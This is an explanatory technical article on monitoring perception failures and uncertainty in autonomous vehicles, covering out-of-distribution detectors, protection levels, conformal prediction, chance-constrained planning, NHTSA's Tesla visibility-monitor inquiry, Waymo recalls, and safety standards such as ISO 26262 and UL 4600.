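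A satellite receiver can use a formula to predict each measurement from its position, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a camera image should contain. Engineers therefore have to monitor neural detectors less directly.

One approach is to look for unfamiliar inputs. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, an older overview, call this out-of-distribution detection and define it as finding inputs whose meaning differs from anything in the training data. They warn that ordinary networks often misclassify such inputs with high confidence, and that recalibrated scores become unreliable far from the training data. A low confidence score is therefore a poor alarm. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the network's internal features instead. Engineers calculate the mean m and covariance C of the features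 for each class of training object, and the monitor then computes a squared distance for every new object with features f:

d² = (f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m)

This has the same form as the NIS. If d² is large for every class, the object is unfamiliar.

However, an unfamiliar object does not always cause an error. A detector may locate an overturned lorry correctly and then miss an ordinary car half hidden behind a hedge. A network that never learned to tell lorries from vans may also give both the same features, in which case the distance stays small. An object the detector misses altogether has no features of its own to test.

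Another approach is to train a second network, the monitor, to predict the detector's failures. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, mark those in which it missed something, and train the monitor to recognise such images. Kuhn's monitors for individual sensors worked this way. Predicting failures is more relevant than detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor can learn only from failures in its training data, and a good detector produces few.

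False alarms are also a serious problem because failures are rare. If a detector fails in one frame out of a thousand, and a monitor catches 95% of those failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of good frames, fewer than 2% of all alarms are genuine. At ten frames a second, there is a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more failures. If its scores for good and bad frames follow two bell curves of equal width, reducing false alarms to one an hour lowers the detection rate from 95% to 23%. Waiting for three alarms in a row helps less than it would if frames were independent, because a false alarm in one frame will probably recur in the next.

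When a camera is blinded, the detector returns an empty list of objects, a particularly dangerous failure that a map can expose. For example, the map may show 20 signs and lane markings ahead, each of which the detector normally finds with a probability of 90%. If misses are independent, the probability of finding five or fewer is about one in 100 billion, so finding only five makes it implausible that the camera is working. This check only works on roads with mapped landmarks.

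### Consistency between modules and over time

Pasquale Antonante, Luca Carlone and colleagues studied how much such comparisons can reveal about a whole perception system. They built on a theory that engineers developed in the 1960s for computers whose processors test one another. Its central quantity is diagnosability, the largest number of simultaneous faults that can always be identified from the pattern of passed and failed tests.

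In a simple case, several modules estimate the position of the same object, and software compares every pair of estimates. Two working modules agree, and a working module disagrees with a faulty one. Two faulty modules agree only if they make the same mistake. With three modules, the software can always identify a single faulty one. With four, two faulty modules that make the same mistake tie with the two working ones. Identifying two faulty modules therefore takes five modules in total, and identifying k takes 2k + 1.

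Few cars have five independent ways of detecting a pedestrian, so checking each detector's output over time is valuable. If the camera detector reports a pedestrian and the lidar detector does not, that comparison alone does not show which is wrong. But if both had reported her for the last 20 frames, and the lidar detector has just stopped detecting her in the middle of an open road, only the lidar detector's output is inconsistent with its earlier output.

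Uber's software would have repeatedly failed tests of consistency over time before the Tempe crash. Within about four seconds, it classified the same woman as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and real objects do not change in that way. But these tests cannot catch an error that stays the same, such as when a detector reports a poster as a pedestrian in every frame or a camera always wrongly places a lorry at 50 m.

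### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility monitor

When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver, who remains responsible for the car. Because FSD observes the road only with cameras, the software cannot check their images against lidar or radar data.

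NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and had identified nine by March 2026. The warnings came late or not at all, and in some crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system.

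These figures do not give a detection rate because all nine cases are crashes. They leave out every occasion when the monitor warned the driver in time, and perhaps many when it failed but no crash followed.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information that would help fill this gap. It asked for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with their thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

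Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any safety tests. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook it when the system really is degraded. NHTSA notes in the letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

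NHTSA also asked for all material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It considers the document particularly relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency also requested the tests behind Tesla's April 2025 statement that a new technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates degradation from glare. Even if the technique works as described, it cannot recover light that fog or dust has scattered before reaching the lens.

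Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". The detection counts for the two monitors were still due on 12 August, but the agency's resumes, letter and memo contain no detection or false-alarm rate. The inquiry appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

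### Protection levels

A monitor either raises an alarm or does not. Determining whether a car's position estimate is good enough to keep it in its lane also requires a bound on how large the error could be when there is no alarm. Aviation engineers call this bound a protection level. The position error should exceed it only with a very small stated probability, for example 10⁻⁷.

For a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the protection level is a multiple of σ. The factor k follows from:

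P(|e| > kσ) = 2 (1 − Φ(k)) = 10⁻⁷

Here e is the error and Φ(k) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below k. The solution is k = 5.33. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If its sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the protection level is 1.07 m, so the car cannot rely on this estimate to stay in its lane. It would need a standard deviation of 0.15 m or less.

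Undetected faults raise the protection level further. In the example with two distance readings, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71 m, which gives a protection level of 3.8 m without faults. If one of the sensors is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, keeping the total risk at 10⁻⁷ means that no more than one fault in a thousand may push the error beyond the bound without triggering the alarm. The most dangerous fault is of intermediate size, about 7 m, which shifts the average by 3.5 m and still escapes the test a few per cent of the time. To cover it, the protection level must rise to about 5 m.

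The factor of 5.33 depends on the far tails of the bell curve, where a learned network's errors are least likely to follow it. Suppose that a network's position error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m in 999 of every 1,000 frames and 2 m in the other, because the network has confused two landmarks. The overall standard deviation is 0.21 m, so the difference would be hard to detect in a routine check. The Gaussian formula gives a protection level of 1.12 m, but the error exceeds this with a probability of 5.8 · 10⁻⁴, almost 6,000 times the stated risk. Meeting the stated risk would require a protection level of 7.8 m.

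The standard deviation alone is not enough to give a useful error bound. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, puts the bound for a risk of 10⁻⁷ at 3,162 standard deviations, or more than 600 m in the example. Aviation engineers instead widen the assumed Gaussian until its tails cover those of the real errors, a method called overbounding. In the example, they would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 m.

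Overbounding requires knowledge of the tails of the error distribution, which are hard to determine for a neural network. To show with 95% confidence that errors exceed a bound with a probability below 10⁻⁷, engineers need about 30 million independent errors, none of them beyond the bound. Successive frames do not count as independent. The audit by Deng and colleagues showed that current networks already fail at a much easier level, with 90% intervals.

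### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed distribution with a sample of real errors. It treats the network as a black box and takes three steps:

1. Run the network on L examples with known true values, the calibration set, and calculate a score s for each, such as the size of the error.
2. Sort the scores and take number p from the bottom as the bound C, where p is (1 − δ)(L + 1), rounded up, and δ is the accepted risk.
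3. Around each new estimate, draw a region that contains every value with a score of no more than C.

The new score s₀ then satisfies:

P(s₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, with 199 calibration errors and δ = 0.05, C is the 190th smallest error. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 190. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, so heavy tails and constant biases only enlarge the region.

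The region can also adapt to the scene. Engineers divide each calibration error by the network's predicted standard deviation, find the bound for these ratios, and multiply that bound by the predicted standard deviation of each new estimate. If the network always understates its errors by a factor of five, the ratios are five times larger and the regions still have the right size.

The proof requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent errors from one distribution are exchangeable, but a new city, a new camera or the first snow of the year generally breaks this condition, because the new error then tends to be larger than the calibration errors.

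Even under exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over conditions, so it has the same weakness as recalibration with a single factor. In the earlier example, with errors of 0.5 m in clear weather and 2 m in fog, a 90% bound is about 2.6 m. It covers practically every error in clear weather but only 80% of those in fog.

Frames from the same drive cause a similar problem, because their errors are more alike than errors from different drives. One solution is to treat each drive as a single example and score it by its largest error. The largest score from 99 drives then bounds every error in a new drive with 99% probability, provided the drives are exchangeable.

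For a risk as small as δ = 10⁻⁷, the calibration set must contain at least 9,999,999 examples. With fewer, p exceeds L and the method returns an infinite bound. Conformal prediction is therefore practical for risks of a few per cent, but with a modest amount of data it cannot provide the protection levels required in aviation.

### Carrying guaranteed sets through SLAM

*Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) carries bounds on individual measurements through a complete mapping system to bound the robot's position. Conformal prediction gives a region for each point the robot measures, and the software encloses that region in a polytope, a solid with flat faces. It then works out which robot poses and landmark positions are compatible with all the polytopes.

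Along a line, a polytope is simply an interval, and the calculation is easy to follow when each measurement is accurate to within 0.5 m:

1. The robot starts at 0 and measures a landmark 10 m ahead. The landmark lies between 9.5 and 10.5 m.
2. It drives on and measures the same landmark 8 m ahead. The robot is therefore between 9.5 − 8.5 = 1.0 m and 10.5 − 7.5 = 3.0 m.
3. It measures a new landmark 12 m ahead, which must lie between 12.5 and 15.5 m.

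If every measurement is within its bound, every interval contains the true value, however the errors are correlated. Kalman filters and factor graphs, by contrast, give correct covariances only if the errors are independent. However, the intervals widen with each step (those above are 1, 2 and 3 m wide) because the method allows for errors that all point in the same direction. Over a hundred steps of this kind, the width grows a hundredfold, whereas the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows only tenfold.

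Additional landmarks reduce the width. If another landmark places the robot between 1.8 and 3.6 m, only the overlap from 1.8 to 3.0 m remains. Loop closures work in the same way. A false loop closure may leave no overlap, and Zeng and colleagues suggest rejecting any loop closure that produces such an empty set. If some overlap remains, however, the set shrinks wrongly and may no longer contain the robot.

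In three dimensions, the constraints on rotations make the exact pose sets too hard to compute. Zeng and colleagues instead solve a simplified optimisation problem that can make a set too large but never too small. In each of six simulated trials, their sets contained all 1,000 poses sampled from the true set. The sets from CLOSURE, an existing method that approximates the true set from the inside, contained between 10% and 87% of them.

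They also simulated a robot on a circular path and compared their method with a Gaussian estimator that reports 99% ellipsoids. With about 15 landmarks in view, the Gaussian ellipsoids missed 9 of 20 true poses and 26 of 120 landmarks by frame 20. The polytopes contained all of them but were generally larger. With only about five landmarks in view, and poses computed by chaining one movement to the next, the polytopes were smaller, with a volume of 1.2 by frame 30, compared with 3.12 for the ellipsoids. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the simulated errors had hard limits, as the method assumes, and the Gaussian estimator ignored the geometry of rotations.

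Zeng and colleagues used Replica, a set of photo-realistic indoor scenes, with three random camera paths for calibration and a target of 99%. The estimated sets enclosed the true path and map but grew quickly without loop closures.

The 99% target applies to each matched point, not to the whole path. The system used 15 matches between successive frames, so adding up their 1% risks gives a probability of at least 85% that all 15 are within their bounds. After seven such steps the added risks exceed 100%, and there is no longer any guarantee for the whole path. To keep 300 matches within their bounds with 99% probability, each would need a risk of 1 in 30,000, and conformal prediction would need about 30,000 calibration examples. A single violation need not exclude the true pose, because the sets are larger than necessary. This may explain why the results were better than the calculation suggests.

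The software is currently too slow to use on a moving robot. With 19 points per frame, placing new landmarks took 9.3 seconds on a desktop computer, chaining two poses took 0.5 or 12 seconds depending on the method, and correcting 20 frames after a loop closure took almost ten minutes. Zeng and colleagues present the software as a research prototype suitable for offline mapping.

The Replica test also used the true camera motion, which a robot would not have, to discard wrong matches between images. Zeng and colleagues argue that wrong matches do not break the guarantee if they are equally common in calibration and in use, but they concede that the sets become looser. For example, if 2% of the calibration matches are wrong by metres, the 99% bound is the error of a wrong match, and every point on the map gets a region metres wide.

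## Acting on an uncertain estimate

A covariance or an error bound makes a vehicle safer only if the planner, the software that chooses the trajectory, uses it. A planner that treats the best estimate as exact will pass a cyclist at the same distance whether her position is uncertain by 5 cm or 50 cm.

### Margins and limits on risk

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and the best estimate of the gap between them is 1 m. If the car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.12 m and the van's 0.16 m, and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation σ of √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2 m. The planner can scale its safety margin to this figure, for example by requiring a gap of at least 3σ, or 0.6 m. In chance-constrained planning, it calculates the probability of contact and compares it with a limit. For a gap g and a Gaussian error:

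P(contact) = 1 − Φ(g / σ)

Φ is the same function as in the protection-level formula, so the example gives 1 − Φ(5), or about 3 in 10 million.

On the road, the planner needs a margin in every direction. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) draw an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarge it by the dimensions of both vehicles. The car's own centre must stay outside this zone. For a probability of 99%, the ellipse extends three standard deviations from the predicted position, or 0.6 m for σ = 0.2 m and 1.5 m for σ = 0.5 m. The rule is cautious because a car driving along the side of the zone has at most a 0.12% chance of contact. Most of the remaining 1% consists of position errors in directions that would not lead to contact.

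A risk limit can also apply to a whole trajectory. Some planners add up the risks at each point, which *An Integrated Localisation, Motion Planning and Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm in Belief Space* (2021) describes as overly conservative. If a trajectory has 30 points and a total limit of 1%, each point may contribute only 0.033%, which requires a gap of 3.4σ instead of 2.3σ. But if the van is half a metre closer than estimated, it is closer at every point, so the planner counts mostly the same risk 30 times.

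Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, apply a limit to a small robot among pedestrians. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Make many random variations of the previous plan.
2. Simulate each one and calculate the probability of a collision at every time step, from the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' future positions.
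3. Discard the variations that exceed the limit and average the rest, giving more weight to those with lower costs.
4. Carry out the first command of the result and start again.

In crowded simulations, the planner's success rate was nearly 28% higher than established planners of the same type achieved. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) points out that any such limit on collision probability applies to the estimated distribution, so the true probability may be higher.

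### Worst cases and unseen space

A worst-case planner calculates every position that another road user could reach and avoids them all, without using probabilities. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds, so a car that strictly followed this rule could hardly drive past an occupied pavement. *RADIUS* (2023) combines reachable sets with a limit on collision probability. The obstacle distributions it uses can come from variants of the Kalman filter.

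Objects that the sensors have never detected have no covariance. To allow for them, a planner can treat unknown space as occupied, so that the car can always stop within the stretch of road it has observed to be clear. If this stretch is 15 m long, the software takes 0.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the speed v must satisfy:

0.5 v + v² / (2 · 7) ≤ 15

The highest permitted speed is 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. With only 5 m of clear road, it is 20 km/h. These limits cover stationary obstacles, but the vehicle must go slower if a child might run out from behind a van.

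The rule works only if the software distinguishes free space from unknown space. A lidar pulse that returns from a wall 40 m away is evidence that the space in front of the wall is free. An empty list of detections from a camera is much weaker evidence, since the camera may be blinded.

### Moving to see better

A planner can also reduce uncertainty by choosing where to drive. In a linear Kalman filter, the covariance does not depend on the readings, so the planner can calculate in advance how uncertain the position would be at the end of each route. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle with 1 m of clearance. The direct route along a blank wall would leave a standard deviation of 0.5 m in the position estimate, and a detour past mapped landmarks would leave 0.2 m. The detour lowers the probability of contact from 2 in 100 to 3 in 10 million.

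Researchers call this planning in belief space. The calculation assumes that the landmarks are where the map shows them. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) warn in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty* that a robot can localise itself wrongly if it ignores errors in the landmarks' positions, and they include those errors in the Bayes filter.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

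Suppose the planner accepts the 1 m gap because the filter reports σ = 0.2 m. The table shows the risk of contact for different true values of σ, and how often a car that passes 50 such gaps a day would touch something.

| True standard deviation | Probability of contact | Average time between contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3 in 10 million | 190 years |
| 0.3 m | 4 in 10,000 | 47 days |
| 0.5 m | 2 in 100 | 21 hours |
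| 1.0 m | 16 in 100 | 3 hours |

If the error is 1.5 times as large as stated, contact is 1,500 times more likely. For the reconstruction networks that Deng and colleagues audited, the actual error was typically 2.4 times as large as stated.

Serfling and colleagues propose testing planners by comparing predicted collision risks with actual outcomes, using two established scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the planner assigned to the actual outcome. The choice between them matters for rare events. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 m, the overconfident planner has a Brier score of 0.0228, hardly worse than the 0.0222 of a planner that uses the true risk. Their log losses differ much more noticeably,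 at 0.34 and 0.11 respectively.

Overstating uncertainty is a problem too. With σ = 0.5 m, keeping the risk at 3 in 10 million requires a gap of 2.5 m, so the car may stop behind a van that it could have passed safely. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. According to Serfling and colleagues, several studies of chance-constrained planners found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, so excessive caution is common.

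Shah and colleagues compared two forecasting networks in the same planner. HAICU, which uses class probabilities as well as positions, produced much better calibrated forecasts than Trajectron++. In their example scene, the car stayed in its lane with HAICU but swerved sharply with Trajectron++ to avoid badly calibrated predictions. They conclude that passing on class uncertainty helps in complex scenes. However, they acknowledge that HAICU lacked its main forecasting advantage in their driving tests, because the nuPlan recordings they used contain no class uncertainty.

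Large uncertainty can make a dangerous situation look safe. Suppose the best estimate places a pedestrian directly in the car's path, and contact occurs if she is within 1 m of the path's centre line. If the standard deviation of the position estimate is σ, the calculated probability of contact is 95% for σ = 0.5 m, 16% for σ = 5 m and 0.8% for σ = 100 m. With a limit of 1%, the planner would brake in the first two cases and drive on in the third.

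This effect, called probability dilution, is familiar from satellite collision warnings. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) calls it paradoxical that poorer data should make a satellite seem safer. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) attributes the effect to a mismatch between probability theory and this use of it, and argues that no single threshold can reliably detect impending collisions. The calculation may be right that fewer than 1% of such encounters will end in contact if σ really is 100 m, but a car can usually slow down and look again without losing much. A keep-out zone avoids the problem because it grows with σ.

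### Fallback manoeuvres

When a monitor reports that perception or localisation has failed, the car can slow down, ask a remote employee for help, stop in its lane or pull over. Engineers call the stopped state that ends such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. The remaining risk depends on the surroundings. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a level crossing or just beyond a bend on a motorway. Pulling over requires a free shoulder and nobody in the way. A Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it because its tracking system had placed her beside the car.

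Even a plain stop depends on the last good estimate. From 30 m/s, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 m. If the car loses all its outside sensors at the start, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² can shift it sideways by 0.5 m in that time. A heading error of 0.3° adds another 0.8 m, which is all the room the car in the protection-level example had on either side. Braking at 7 m/s² shortens the stop to 64 m but makes a collision from behind more likely. Pulling over usually takes longer and requires more knowledge of the surroundings, which is already in doubt. A second, independent perception channel could guide the manoeuvre, provided the same event had not disabled it.

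### Perceiving and acting in Waymo's recalls

A planner can also respond badly to a correct estimate. Waymo describes such a case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April an unoccupied robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected potentially impassable flood water and slowed down, but drove on. The incident led to a recall of the driving systems in 3,791 vehicles.

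The failure was therefore at least partly in the response. The filing does not give the probability the software assigned to the road being impassable, and Waymo left the cause field blank. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted in May that the final remedy was still under development.

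The division is less clear for construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo reports that six robotaxis in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on 11 and 19 April and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the May events to the vehicles wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The report's field for the cause is again blank.

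Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. If entering a zone at speed is 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, a car should slow down whenever the probability of a zone exceeds about 1%. A planner that acts only on the most probable explanation would not slow down unless that probability exceeded 50%.

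By 29 June all the affected driverless vehicles had the new software, but similar events followed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came after an update on 6 November that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country.

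On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins, linking to that filing, quotes the description "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The description covers both perception and action but does not attribute the events to one or the other. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that none of the events caused a collision or injury, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

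A second recall filed that day concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the software lost track of the officer or stopped applying the last command. A tracker that allows for occlusion could prevent the first error, while preventing the second would require a rule for how long a command remains valid.

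### How the standards divide the problem

Four documents cover different sources of risk and the argument that ties them together:

| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A faulty clock shifts the lidar's time stamps |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from insufficient performance without a fault, and from foreseeable misuse | Working camera software places a lorry 19 m too near |
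| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | The training recordings contain hardly any lorries |
| UL 4600 | The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe | The argument that such errors are rare enough, or that the car can cope with them |

Waymo's filings on flooding and construction zones mention no broken component. If there was none, those events belong under ISO 21448.

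In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that under ISO 26262, engineers first identify the hazards of the whole car and derive safety goals from them. Each goal has an integrity level from A to D, which determines how much rigour it requires. Engineers then translate the goals into requirements for individual components. Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude that a neural network can't be safe on its own, because safety is a property of the whole system.

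### Uncertainty as safety evidence

Papers on uncertainty estimation often cite safety as their motivation. Aravantinos and Schlicht object that the connection is largely a "gut feeling", which such papers assert without explaining how the estimate would make a car safer. They propose treating uncertainty as a fault detector that runs while the car is driving. This requires four things:

1. A list of specific faults, such as a missed pedestrian or a heading that is wrong by more than 10°.
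2. A threshold on the uncertainty above which the system assumes a fault.
3. A measurement of diagnostic coverage, the share of actual faults that the detector catches.
4. A safe reaction to each detected fault.

In standards, such detectors are mostly meant for random hardware failures. Ordinary software fails systematically, so the same input in the same state always gives the same error, and engineers can reproduce and fix it. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks resemble hardware in one respect, because a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss them in a slightly shifted copy.

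Good calibration does not guarantee good fault detection. A network that reports its overall average error for every frame is calibrated on average, but its uncertainty never changes and so cannot reveal a fault. Another network might understate every error by a factor of five and still rank the errors correctly. With a suitable threshold it could be a good fault detector, but a planner that used its σ uncorrected would leave far too little room. Fault detection and planning therefore need separate tests. Neither use of the uncertainty estimate helps with a pedestrian the network misses, because it produces no estimate for that pedestrian.

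Proving coverage also takes a lot of driving. ISO 26262 classes 99% coverage as high for hardware. Demonstrating 99% with 95% confidence requires testing on 299 independent faults of the relevant kind and detecting all of them. If a network produces one such fault per 1,000 hours of driving, collecting that many takes about 300,000 hours.

Engineers cannot realistically verify a contact probability of 3 in 10 million by counting contacts, because this would take about 10 million passes without one. They can check the σ that the planner uses with far fewer passes. The van should be more than 0.4 m closer than estimated in about 2% of passes if σ is 0.2 m, compared with 21% if it is actually 0.5 m. A hundred independent passes measured against an accurate reference would distinguish the two values.

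That test provides little evidence about rare, large errors. If the gap estimate had the heavy-tailed error from the protection-level example, ten times larger in one case out of 1,000, a hundred passes would probably reveal nothing unusual. Yet the chance of contact at a 1 m gap would be 3 in 10,000, about a thousand times the planner's figure. A safety case that relies on the planner's figure needs separate evidence about such errors, for example from tests under the conditions that cause them.
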